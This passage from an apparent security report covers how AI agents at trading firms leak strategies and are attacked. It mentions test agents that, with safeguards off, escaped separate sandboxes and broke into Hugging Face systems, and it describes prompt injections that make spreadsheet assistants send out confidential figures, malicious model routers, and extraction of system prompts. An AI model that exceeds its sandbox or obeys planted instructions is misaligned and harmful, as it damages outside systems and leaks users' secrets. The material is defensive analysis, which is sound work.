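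*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives more support to aggregation. The researchers fed a system negative posts about Apple over one month of 2021, so that these made up 15% to 75% of what its social media analyst read. The attack lowered a single agent's return by 5 to 6 percentage points. When one agent coordinated three analysts, the return fell by 0.6 to 4.4 points.

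Two other designs kept the loss to about 1.3 points or less. In one, one agent argued the optimistic case and another the pessimistic case to a third. In the other, three agents with overlapping duties reported to a fourth, which gave less weight to outliers. The designs ranked similarly on a second model. But the news and company data were not manipulated, so the other analysts had reliable evidence to weigh against the posts, and one month of one stock is a very small sample. In a falling market, the same pessimism might have raised returns.

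*Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, also reports weaknesses in every role of a trading system. It uses the same four roles and five attacks as Na and colleagues, so it may come from the same project and should not count as independent confirmation.

The studies agree that a single agent reading everything is a poor choice. In Na and colleagues' tests of attacks meant to trigger a purchase, a single agent using GPT-4.1 failed 70% of the time, while the four arrangements failed 29% to 48% of the time. The benefit was smaller with Qwen, where the single agent failed 88% of the time and the arrangements 60% to 82%. An aggregator is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a firm should test it on its own model, in both directions, with true news as well as false.

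Profits should also be tested separately. In Na and colleagues' simulation, voting earned the most when nobody attacked, beating holding the assets by 12.3 percentage points, but false news aimed at purchases cut that lead to 0.3 points. The central agent's lead over holding fell only from 5.4 points to 1.4. Extra agents also add delay, so the news may no longer be worth trading on by the time they decide.

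The last agent in the sequence needs particular protection. When Na and colleagues inserted a message telling the risk manager to suspend its controls, the system made the attacker's trade on 96% to 99% of eligible days. The attack required access to the inside of the system, but the result is a strong reason not to let one model both enforce the safety rules and make the final decision.

### A cap on what one unverified item can do

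Wang and Saxena propose five defences against false information but have measured only one, the aggregator. The other four, which remain untested on trading agents, are acting only on claims the issuer has signed, demanding stronger evidence for larger trades, requiring independent feeds to agree, and reducing a position when the evidence for it is uncertain.

A cap is the easiest of these ideas to add, because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a report is true. The example fund could limit the effect of one unverified item to 0.5% of its capital, or $1 million. Its software would ask the agent for two target positions, one based on verified information alone (p₀) and one based on everything (p₁), and then calculate:

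final position = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀, limited to between −$1 million and +$1 million)

If the agent would keep its $4 million position based on verified information alone but sell all of it after seeing an unconfirmed arrest report, the fund sells only $1 million. If the report is false and the fund buys back what it sold at a 5% higher price, it loses $50,000 instead of $200,000. The fund can request both decisions at the same time, so the method adds cost but little delay. Asking the agent which item caused its decision would be cheaper but less reliable, because a deceived agent may give the wrong reason.

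The cap costs the fund money when the report is true. The fund delays $3 million of its sale and loses $75,000 if the shares fall another 2.5% before confirmation arrives. When the report is false, the cap saves $150,000, so the fund again breaks even if the chance of a false report is one in three. Most capped items will be less likely than that to be false, so the cap works as insurance. The fund gives up some profit on true reports so that one forged post can't cause a large loss.

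The fund should apply the $1 million limit to all unverified information about a company combined, because ten false posts about the same company could get around a limit that applied to each post separately. It also needs a limit on the total across companies, because false reports about 20 of them could otherwise move $20 million, or 10% of its capital. If no confirmation arrives by a set deadline, the position should return to p₀, so that an attacker cannot add another $1 million each day. When the agent saves unverified information to its memory, the note must keep the unverified label.

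Wang and Saxena's published test software includes a more flexible version that gives each news item a trust score and raises the cap on trade size with the score, but they report no results for it. With a sliding scale, an attacker can increase the size of the trade by giving a false item any feature that raises its score. Two levels, verified and unverified, are cruder but harder to exploit. Neither version helps when a false item passes verification, so orders based on verified news need account-wide limits too.

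## Stopping outside searches from revealing a strategy

A research agent can reveal a planned trade even if nobody has tampered with anything it reads, because search companies and data vendors see its queries. A filter that scans for confidential files leaving the firm won't catch this, because the queries don't contain any.

Human analysts' searches leak information in the same way, but agents send far more requests. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025), agents visited 70 to 140 websites for each question. An agent may also copy a name or figure from the firm's private notes into a search, because specific searches return better results.

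### Five ordinary queries that reveal a merger trade

Suppose the example fund thinks that an invented manufacturer, Birch Industrial, will soon offer its own shares to buy a smaller one, Alder Pumps. The fund plans to buy Alder's shares and bet against Birch's. Before the fund places any orders, its research agent makes five queries.

| Query | What it suggests on its own |
| --- | --- |
| Alder's largest shareholders | Routine research on Alder |
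| Birch's cash and debt | Routine research on Birch |
| Market shares of American pump makers | Interest in the industry |
| What Alder's lenders can demand if its owner changes | Someone is thinking about a takeover of Alder |
| The cost of borrowing Birch's shares | A possible bet against Birch, since traders borrow shares to make one |

Someone who sees all five can work out the buyer, the target and both halves of the trade. This is mosaic leakage, and a simple formula shows how quickly it builds up:

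odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅

Each r is the probability that a fund planning this trade makes the query, divided by the probability that a fund not planning it does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 and every r is 10. One query raises the odds to 1 to 1,000, but five raise them to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If the observer sees just three, the probability is about 9%. The formula treats the queries as independent evidence, which exaggerates the effect, because any fund that follows Alder will probably ask several of these questions.

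### What downloads of company filings have revealed

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) records visits to EDGAR, its free website of company filings, and publishes many of these records in its *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015). In the records for 2003 to 2017, the SEC masked only the last part of each visitor's internet address, so researchers could match many addresses to the firms that owned them.

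Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2020), in *Information flows among rivals and corporate investment*, found that a company's downloads of another's filings increased in the months before it announced a takeover, especially the last three. When downloads were one standard deviation higher, the odds of a takeover the following year were 55% to 61% higher. Ranking pairs of companies by downloads alone would put a pair that went on to merge above a pair that didn't about 73% of the time. Since very few pairs merge, an observer relying only on downloads would still raise many false alarms.

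Funds left similar traces to those corporate buyers. *IQ from IP* (Gurun, 2020) reports that fund managers downloaded filings from a small and stable set of companies, and that their trades in those companies predicted future performance better than their other trades. Anyone watching the downloads could have learned which companies a fund had its best ideas about.

A sudden change in which companies a firm researches is especially revealing. Activist investors buy a stake in a company and press it to change. *Shining a Light on Strategically Leaked Plans of Activist Investors* (Flugum, Lee and Souther, 2020) found that some investment firms downloaded a target's filings in the ten days before an activist disclosed its stake, after ignoring the company for the previous 50 days. These firms did so repeatedly for the same activist's targets, and the paper concluded that the activist had tipped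 them off. An agent produces the same burst of downloads whenever someone gives it a new company to research.

The SEC's newer public records, which cover May 2020 to June 2025, leave out some of this information. That protects a fund from other users of the records, but the SEC and every commercial vendor can still see who visits their own services.

### MosaicLeaks

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent's web searches reveal about the private documents it reads. It uses 1,001 research tasks, 790 of which require both private documents and web pages. Each task is a chain of questions, and the agent needs the answer to one question to work on the next. In one example, the agent makes two searches about a food retailer's traffic growth in 2020, then a third that contains the figure 15%. An observer who sees all three can guess that the retailer's traffic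 grew by 15%, although no single search reveals this.

The observer was another language model that saw only the web searches, in order. The researchers measured three levels of leakage:

- **Intent leakage:** the observer works out which questions the agent is researching.
- **Answer leakage:** the observer correctly answers a question about the private documents when someone asks it.
- **Full-information leakage:** the observer states a true private fact without a question to guide it.

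The main measure, which excludes intent, is the share of tasks in which the observer got at least one private answer or fact fully or partly right. The table shows results for six models on 344 test tasks, first with ordinary instructions and then with an added warning that searches can leak private information.

| Model | Tasks solved | Private facts leaked | Intent leaked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
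| Qwen3-4B | 48.7% → 44.5% | 34.0% → 25.5% | 51.1% → 39.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% → 50.1% | 33.4% → 27.2% | 45.8% → 36.6% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% → 51.6% | 39.6% → 39.9% | 53.8% → 54.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% → 58.3% | 42.9% → 34.8% | 42.2% → 35.9% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% → 25.6% | 19.1% → 17.9% | 25.3% → 23.5% |
| Gemma4-31B | 63.6% → 60.8% | 9.7% → 1.9% | 25.8% → 14.9% |

Gemma solved the most tasks and leaked the fewest facts, so a model can research well without leaking more. The warning cut Gemma's leakage by four-fifths, but it didn't reduce StepFun's, and GPT-OSS still leaked in a third of tasks. A firm can't rely on such a warning without testing it on its own model. Where the warning helped, it seems to have worked mainly by making the models search the web less, not by making them word their searches better.

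Training an agent only to succeed at research made it leak more. Gurung and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for finding and choosing the right documents. The share of tasks it solved rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but the share in which it leaked private facts rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. It made almost twice as many web searches, which gave the observer more queries from which to infer those facts. Two other small models also leaked more after this training.

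The researchers' remedy adds a penalty for revealing searches. A small model, trained on the observer's earlier results, estimates the probability P that a set of searches leaks something. Each new batch of searches gets two penalties, and the larger one counts:

penalty for the batch alone = max(0, P(new) − 0.5)

penalty for what it adds = max(0, P(earlier and new) − max(P(earlier), 0.5))

Suppose a new batch of searches has a 30% chance of leaking and the earlier searches have a 40% chance, but all of them together have an 80% chance. The first penalty is zero and the second is 0.3, so the agent learns to avoid searches that look harmless separately but are likely to leak in combination.

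This training cut the share of tasks in which Qwen3-4B leaked private facts from 34.0% to 6.5%, and raised the share in which it answered every question correctly from 48.7% to 58.1%. When trained with only the first penalty, it leaked private facts in 15.1% of tasks. The trained agent made more web searches than the original, but it named the company in 17% of them instead of 43%.

The remedy worked less well on intent, which still leaked in 24.2% of tasks. Gurung and colleagues treat intent as the mildest level, but in the merger example the intent is what must stay secret. On a set of 100 tasks, the original observer recovered the trained agent's intent 19% of the time, while a stronger observer, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, recovered it 76% of the time from the same searches. Opus also judged the answers, so part of the gap may be due to more lenient marking.

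These rates are not estimates for a trading firm, because the private documents were synthetic business files about three companies and included no trading research. The observer also saw every web search for a task, with no one else's searches mixed in. A real search company might see only some of a fund's queries, but it could collect them for years, while the observer saw one task at a time.

### What outsiders can infer without seeing the queries

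Encryption hides the words of a search from an internet provider, but usually not which websites the agent contacts. Jeong and colleagues gave a language model the list of sites an agent had visited and asked it to reconstruct the question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reconstructions scored 0.77 for matching the original's purpose and 0.52 for matching its subject. An observer might learn, for example, that a fund is studying takeovers without learning which companies are involved. The 20 test questions covered general topics, so it isn't clear how well this would work on a fund's searches.

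The size and timing of encrypted messages between an agent and its model can also reveal something about their content. *Whisper Leak* (2025) used them to detect whether a conversation was about a chosen topic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) could tell 76.7% of the time which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent, and up to 90.7% of the time which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing. But the categories were as broad as "coding" and "research", the models were small and run in a laboratory, and the classifier was given all the possible answers in advance. For a fund, this looks like a much smaller risk than the searches themselves.

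A website's owner can learn about an agent's private question from the links the agent chooses. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, showed that an attacker who controls some of those links can reconstruct the question, even though the agent sends no private text. The attack scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 means recovering every concept with no errors, and four existing defences lowered the score by less than 0.03.

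Queries can also reach people the firm has never dealt with. In November 2025, TechSpot reported that ChatGPT users' prompts had appeared in a Google tool that shows website owners which searches brought up their pages. OpenAI said only a small number had leaked. According to heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*, the company said it had fixed an error but did not directly confirm the cause.

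### What orders reveal

Even a firm that never searches the web reveals something when it trades. Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues studied funds that had to sell large portfolios quickly in *Brokers and order flow leakage*. Other clients of the brokers handling the sales were more likely to trade against the fund than to buy from it. Those that traded against it earned about 0.25% over ten days and raised the fund's selling costs by 40%. Forced sales are unusually large and urgent, so an ordinary order would probably leak less.

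*Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026) examines Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange where orders can be linked to a trader's address. Observers could partly detect large orders that traders had split into small pieces. According to the study, the same may not be true in traditional markets, where orders are anonymous.

Both studies concern a single large trade in progress, which is easier to detect than the trading rule behind it. Spreading orders across several brokers limits what each one sees but gives more people some information about the trading.

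### Keeping local copies and buying data in bulk

The best protection is to make outside requests that don't depend on what the firm is researching. If the example fund each night downloads every new filing from the 500 companies it follows, and the agent searches those copies, EDGAR's records look the same whether or not the fund is planning a merger trade. A bulk subscription gives the same protection for commercial data, because the vendor sends the borrowing cost of every share and doesn't learn that the fund looked up Birch.

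The firm could answer three of the five merger queries from filings and a fourth from the borrowing data. It would send out only the question about pump makers' market shares, which does not include either company's name.

Liang and colleagues' own defence follows the same principle. It fetches a fixed number of pages regardless of the private question and lets the agent choose among them locally. This lowered the attack's score from 0.89 to 0.39.

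The fund has to pay for licences, storage and its own search software, and its copies are always slightly out of date. It also can't copy the whole web. When the agent does search outside, the request is more revealing than before because it is no longer mixed in with routine ones. The connections that FactSet and LSEG now offer to agents encourage firms to query outside providers instead, since they make it easy to ask about one company at a time.

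Agents may be able to visit fewer websites without making their reports much worse. When Jeong and colleagues limited their agents to 10% of the usual sites, a language model still rated the reports at about 8.5, while the score for guessing the question's purpose fell from 0.77 to 0.61. At 2% of the sites, the rating fell to 7.7. A fund could lose more than these ratings suggest, because the obscure source it drops may be the one its competitors haven't read.

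### Rewriting queries before they leave

A firm can route all outside queries through a gateway, software that removes or changes revealing details. Gurung and colleagues tested two simple versions on the untrained Qwen3-4B. Removing names the agent had seen in private documents cut leakage from 34.0% to 11.6% without reducing the number of tasks solved. Removing every name cut leakage to 3.8%, but the agent solved 42.5% of tasks instead of 48.7%. Using the first version with the trained agent brought leakage down to 2.0%.

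This would help less in the merger example. In MosaicLeaks, the agent mostly had to hide facts about its own company, whose name it could often leave out of its searches. The fund needs to hide its interest in another company, Alder, and a search that leaves out Alder's name will find very little. The gateway can widen the query instead, for example by requesting loan terms for every pump maker and discarding the ones it doesn't need. That means paying for more data and waiting longer for it.

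The gateway should check each query together with the firm's earlier ones, because none of the five merger queries would look alarming on its own. The gateway will therefore hold a complete record of the firm's research, which the firm must protect as carefully as the strategy.

### Adding decoy queries

Decoys are fake research projects that run alongside the real one. If the fund ran five perfectly believable decoys, an observer guessing which of the six projects was real would be right one time in six. Decoys are less effective in practice. In Jeong and colleagues' test, five decoys lowered the score for guessing the question's purpose from 0.77 to 0.57, or to 0.65 when the researchers also shuffled the order of the sites.

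Running five decoys costs roughly six times as much in model and data fees, and it can slow the real work. Changing the decoys each day also reveals the real project. If the fund researches Alder for ten days and picks five random decoys from its 500 companies each day, Alder appears ten times, while any other company appears 0.1 times on average. To avoid this, the fund would have to keep the same decoys throughout and give each a full set of believable queries. Because of the expense, decoys make most sense for a few valuable projects that need the open web.

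### Separating private and public research

Another option is to use two agents. One searches the web but can't see the firm's notes, positions or plans. The other sees all of these and reads the first agent's results, but has no outside connection, so it can't put a secret figure into a search.

This works only if the private agent can't send questions back, because the questions would reveal the secret. The firm therefore can't do research in which a private finding leads to a new web search, as in many of the MosaicLeaks tasks. A person who asks the public agent about Alder also reveals an interest in Alder. The fund could avoid this by having the public agent write a weekly report on each of the 500 companies, but it would pay for hundreds of reports that nobody reads.

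### Measuring what still leaks

A firm can find out what its defences miss by trying to infer its own strategy from the requests it sends out. It records every outgoing search, page request and data request, then groups them by recipient, since a search company and a data vendor see different requests. Someone with no inside knowledge, or a language model, then tries to identify the company, the direction of the trade and the reason for it from each group.

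The logs are as sensitive as the strategy, so sending them to an outside model would create a new leak. The firm can instead run a model on its own computers, or test on logs from finished trades that are no longer secret. The model should be as strong as the firm can get, because Opus found much more than the original observer in MosaicLeaks.

The firm should compare the observer's score with guessing. An observer guessing from a list of 20 companies would be right 5% of the time, so one who picks the right company in 12 of 40 past projects, or 30%, has learned a lot from the queries. The firm can then repeat the same projects with a defence switched on and see how both the observer's score and the quality of the research change. It should also test a month of queries together, because a defence that hides each project separately may still reveal a pattern across them.

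## Closing the routes by which agents and vendors disclose a strategy

An agent's ordinary searches reveal a strategy gradually, but the agent can also disclose a whole document at once, for example by following instructions planted in a text it reads. A vendor that handles the agent's messages can also keep copies of them.

### How a planted document gets data out

An employee might ask the agent an ordinary question that requires both a confidential file and an outside one, such as a spreadsheet of industry statistics. If the outside file contains a prompt injection, the agent may copy confidential figures into a link, a message or a tool request. The data leave the firm when the software loads the link, sends the message or runs the tool, but the employee may see only a normal answer.

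Spreadsheet assistants are especially exposed because analysts paste outside data next to their own models, and some formulas contact websites. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* says the controls companies built against malicious macros don't help, because the dangerous content is now plain text in a cell. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI vendors and so has an interest in finding such flaws, published three demonstrations: *CellShock* on Claude for Excel, *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* on a product from the finance software company Ramp, and *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*. In each one, a user imported outside data containing hidden instructions into a workbook that held a confidential financial model.

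| Assistant | What leaked | Did the user approve it? | Was it fixed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude for Excel | A summary of the model, including revenue growth and margins | Yes, but the request did not show the formula | Partly: Anthropic added a clearer warning in November 2025 |
| Ramp Sheets AI | Figures from the model | No, the product did not ask | Yes, on 16 March 2026, according to Ramp |
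| ChatGPT for Google Sheets | The model and other files, 12 workbooks in all | No, although the user had switched automatic edits off | Not known: PromptArmor published on 25 May 2026, having received only an automated reply from OpenAI |

The attack spread furthest in the ChatGPT case because the stolen spreadsheet model contained a link to another workbook. The attacker's script followed that link and then others, using the permissions the user had given the assistant. Pressing the stop button did not end a script that was already running. A firm assessing the risk of such an assistant should therefore consider everything the user's account can open.

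The Claude case shows that an approval step can fail to prevent a leak. The user approved "Add visualization" without being able to see that the image's URL contained company figures. Anthropic's new warning shows the formula, but when PromptArmor retested the product, the warning did not always appear and could not display certain invisible characters. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, resisted the attack much better. In some runs, the assistant also treated the image as having failed to load and replaced it with an ordinary chart, which erased the evidence from the workbook. Only a log of outgoing requests, stored elsewhere, would have recorded the leak.

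A fund's workbook of price targets and position sizes could leak in the same way, although these demonstrations involved a financial model rather than a trading strategy, and nobody lost real data.

### Keeping the strategy out of the system prompt

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every user's request. It is tempting to write the firm's rules for picking shares there so that the agent applies them every time, but it is also one of the easiest places to steal them from. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt is "a competitive sport", the law professor James Grimmelmann says in Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*.

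The model may fail to follow an instruction to keep the prompt secret. A filter that blocks the prompt's exact wording will miss a paraphrase or a translation. Every call to the model also includes the prompt, so every company that handles the traffic receives it.

The firm can instead keep the rule in ordinary software and give the agent a tool that returns only the result. Someone could still work out the rule by asking enough questions. Suppose the example fund buys only companies whose debt is below a secret multiple of profit, somewhere between 0 and 10. An insider who can submit invented companies and get a yes or no can halve the range with each question. After ten questions, the remaining range is:

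10 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

The tool should therefore accept only real companies, and the firm should limit and log the questions. This takes some development work and makes the agent less flexible, because it cannot explain or adapt a rule it has no access to.

### Routers that read and alter model traffic

Many agents reach their model through a router, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards each one to one of several model suppliers. Routers make it easy to switch models and can lower costs. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the router holds every prompt, reply and tool result in readable form while it processes the request. Encryption protects the connections on either side of the router, but not the text inside it.

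Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers. They bought access to 28 from online marketplaces and found 400 free ones in public communities. As Crosley (2026) describes in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox, carried out every tool call it returned, and watched for harmful effects. They also exposed planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service and the key to a crypto wallet to the routers.

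| What the router did | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Led to someone using a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted crypto wallet | 0 | 1 |

Two of the nine routers that altered tool calls hid the tampering. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other altered calls only when the agent was running without human approval on projects in certain programming languages. A firm that tested either router briefly might have missed the tampering.

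For a trading firm, the 17 routers are more worrying than the nine, and 17 is probably an undercount because the researchers could detect a stolen credential only when someone used it. If a router's operator copied a memo about planned trades and bought the shares first, the test would not detect it. The zero for paid routers is not very reassuring, because the sample included only 28 of them and the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

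Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out enterprise services, so its rates are not estimates for the suppliers a hedge fund would choose. But a reputable router can pass traffic to a less secure one, and the customer sees only the first router. The researchers set up deliberately weak relays, which other operators added to their own chains. Those relays exposed 99 credentials from 440 coding sessions run by strangers. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran tools without asking for approval. A contract with a router operator should name every other company that will handle the traffic.

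Defences against altered tool calls do little to keep a strategy secret. A gate that allowed downloads only from approved sites and packages blocked every altered call in the researchers' basic test and wrongly blocked 1% of normal commands, but an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that model suppliers sign their tool calls so that the customer can detect any change, though the router could still read everything. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router in sealed hardware, which is meant to keep the router's operator from reading the traffic.

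The simplest solution is to connect directly to the model supplier and give up the convenience of a router. A firm can also run its own router, but then it has to keep the software up to date. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, that let any logged-in user make it send the firm's model-supplier keys to an outside address. The developers fixed the flaw in August 2026.

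### The Binance theft and its internal AI tool

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, and used one of the company's own AI tools to get further into its systems. The use of that tool makes the case relevant to a fund, but the evidence is indirect because the hackers took money rather than a trading strategy.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) gives Binance's account of the attack. In June, an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed and replaced his device, but the attackers had already learned about his role and colleagues. In September, fake recruiters persuaded another employee to download a coding assignment that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used that employee's computer and the internal AI tool to take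 control of two more engineers' devices, one of which had permission to deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run the script that attacked the wallets.

People disagree about how much AI mattered. The day after the theft, specialists said in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that they saw no sign of AI, but Binance had not yet disclosed the tool. Changpeng Zhao, the exchange's co-founder, says in Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier* that AI now finds flaws in code far faster than people can. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, the security executive Ori Segal regards the hijacked tool as the new element and says that the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the overly broad permissions did not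 require a language model.

Segal's view fits the published facts best. Nothing in Binance's account suggests that the attackers used AI to find a flaw in its code, but the company's own tool helped them get from one compromised laptop to two more. The reports do not establish whether the attackers tricked the tool's model or used the access it already had, so the theft is not evidence about prompt injection. Accounts also differ on what the tool reached. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* says that the attackers took over the engineers' wallets, not their devices.

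Binance said its security software did not detect the September malware. A trading firm should therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes control an employee's laptop, and check what the attacker could do to everyone else through that employee's AI tools.

### Fewer permissions and separate sessions

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, argues that a firm should treat the model as untrusted and enforce its own rules in software outside the model. The paper examines 11 real attacks on agents, all of which moved information somewhere it should not have gone. At least six relied on overly broad permissions.

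The example fund could give its research agent a credential that opens only one company's notes and expires when the task ends. However, someone has to decide what each task needs, and the agent will fail if the permissions are too narrow. Automating this decision is difficult because users describe tasks in ordinary language and change them as they go. A second model could set the permissions, but an attacker might fool that model too.

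Giving each trading desk its own agent session, with its own files, memory and credentials, limits how much a single attack can expose. A planted document that reaches one desk can then expose only that desk's secrets. Memory also needs to be kept separate between one session and the next, because instructions planted in one can carry over to later ones. In one of the 11 attacks, planted instructions entered ChatGPT's saved memories and made its Mac app send all the user's later conversations to the attacker.

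Sessions that share a service are not fully separate. The paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI was testing agents in separate sandboxes with some safeguards switched off. The agents communicated with one another and reached the internet through a shared software download service, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No outside attacker was directing them. A fund should check whether its document index and download services could similarly connect agents on different desks.

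Separation also prevents desks from using each other's research. That is a loss for a firm such as Bridgewater, which saves its agents' findings in a common store for reuse.

### Rules on where labelled data may go

Permissions control what an agent can open, but not what it does with the contents afterwards. Information-flow control adds a label to each piece of data and checks the labels whenever something is about to leave. Since nobody can yet trace reliably which inputs shaped a model's answer, the answer has to carry the labels of everything the model read:

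labels(output) = labels(input₁) ∪ labels(input₂) ∪ …

The software then sends the output only if the destination is cleared for every label on it. If an agent reads a press release and the file of planned orders, the memo it writes carries the "planned orders" label. The memo can go to the fund's trader but not into a web search. Instructions hidden in the press release cannot change this, because the check depends only on the labels and the destination.

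The weakness of this method is that labels accumulate quickly. If 2% of the items an agent reads are secret, the chance that a session of 40 items includes at least one is:

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

With 100 items, it is 87%. Soon almost everything the agent writes counts as secret and cannot leave. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and treats it as an open research problem. One proposal is to remove an input, see how much the output changes, and drop that input's label if the effect is small. Tests by Choi and colleagues showed that strict tracking can also make an agent much less useful.

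A firm can allow exceptions, such as letting a person release a particular memo, but each one takes time and gives an attacker someone to deceive. A simpler approach is to have the agent do its outside research first. As soon as it opens a secret file, the software blocks outside requests for the rest of the session. The drawback, as with separate public and private agents, is that a secret finding can't lead to a new web search. The firm also has to decide which labels of data the model supplier may receive, because the supplier is the first outside party to get everything the agent reads.

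### Approved destinations and planted markers

A list of approved destinations blocks every outside address the firm has not approved. It works well for an agent that needs only a broker and two data vendors, but poorly for one that searches the open web. Someone has to maintain the list, and work stops whenever a legitimate site is missing. In the router study, every normal command the gate wrongly blocked was a download from a site missing from its list.

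Approving a whole website is often too broad. Willison describes an email assistant, Superhuman AI, that could load images only from certain sites, including one of Google's. An attacker used a Google form on that site to collect dozens of a user's emails, some about money. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a similar problem in an Anthropic agent, which uploaded a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The list of approved sites should therefore specify the firm's own account and the permitted action as well as the site's address.

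Harmless-looking commands need the same scrutiny. In another of the 11 attacks, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for one that checks whether another computer is reachable. The attacker used that command to send out secret keys.

Planted markers are unique strings that a firm puts in its confidential files and nowhere else. If one appears in an outgoing request, the firm's gateway can block the request and raise an alarm. Markers cost almost nothing and rarely cause false alarms. But they catch only copied text, and in the Claude for Excel demonstration the assistant sent a summary, which might well have left a marker out. A planted credential reveals a thief who tries to use it, even if the firm never detected the leak. Giving each supplier a different credential would also show which supplier leaked it.

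### Supplier terms and self-hosting

A contract can limit what a model supplier keeps. Beyond what regulators require, the firm should find out how long the supplier stores prompts and replies, which of its staff can read them, whether it trains models on them, and which other companies receive them. The firm should ask the same about files, saved memories and error logs, since deleting prompts quickly is of little use if the same text remains in a log for a year.

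If a vendor deletes prompts immediately after processing them, a later intruder has less to steal. But the vendor can still read them during processing, and the firm cannot easily check that they were deleted. The firm also loses a record that could help it investigate an attack, so it has to keep and protect its own log.

Running the model on the firm's own computers keeps the strategy from the model supplier, but the firm has to pay for hardware and specialists and may have to accept a weaker model. Suppose this costs the example fund an extra $1 million a year, and a leak of its notes would cost $4 million in the first year, as estimated earlier. Self-hosting would then pay for itself in that year only if the chance of a leak through the supplier were above 25%, which seems far higher than the risk with a reputable company. A fund 100 times larger with the same percentage returns would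 lose $400 million, so the same spending would break even at a 0.25% chance. The larger fund's system would cost more, but probably not 100 times more.

Self-hosting does nothing about planted documents if the agent still has an outside connection.

### Whether trade-secret law protects a stolen strategy

American law protects a trade secret if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, others do not know it and could not readily discover it by proper means, and its secrecy gives it economic value. According to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026), someone who obtains it by theft or deception may be liable. Someone who arrives at the same idea independently or by reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works) generally is not.

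No court has decided which side of this line prompt injection falls on. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued its rival Pathway over attempts to extract its system prompt. The defendants replied that the prompt was not secret because anyone could ask the assistant for it. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* reports that OpenEvidence then dropped its trade-secret claim.

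Lawyers disagree about whether prompting a model to reveal its secrets is an improper way to obtain them. The law firm Kilpatrick thinks courts would probably treat prompt injection as improper, but lawyers quoted by Bloomberg Government doubt that merely asking a model for its secrets would count. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that breaking a website's terms of service does not turn lawful reverse engineering into an improper method. Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) suggests that any information a system gives a legitimate user could count as readily available, unless the court considers the technique itself improper.

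A fund whose private agent obeyed a planted document would probably have a stronger case than OpenEvidence, because hiding instructions in a file looks much more like deception than a member of the public questioning a product on sale. The fund would still have to prove that it took reasonable measures to keep its strategy secret. Records of its permissions and supplier contracts would help, but a strategy written into a system prompt that every employee could query would not.

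Repeated questioning of a tool raises a different problem, because each answer may be harmless on its own. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* discusses *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a bot collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court accepted that taking so many could be unlawful even though no single quote was secret. The same argument might apply to someone who reconstructs a trading rule from thousands of answers.

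Winning in court would not restore the strategy. Damages can compensate for past losses, but they cannot make a signal secret again.

### Why firms may not report leaks

None of the spreadsheet demonstrations, the router tests or the Binance theft exposed a fund's trading strategy. Public cases of an agent leaking one appear to be extremely rare. This is weak evidence that strategies are safe, because a firm might never discover such a leak. Copying a strategy leaves the original files in place, and the later fall in returns looks like the ordinary decay of a signal.

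A firm that discovers a leak has good reasons to keep quiet. Announcing it could alarm clients and show competitors that the stolen material is worth having. A lawsuit might require the firm to describe the strategy in some detail, if only to the judge and the other side.

Employees may also not tell their employer about a leak. Segal points out that to report being tricked by a fake interview, an employee has to admit to looking for another job on a work computer. He advises companies to promise in advance that nobody who reports such an incident will be punished.

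## Setting order limits and halts outside the model

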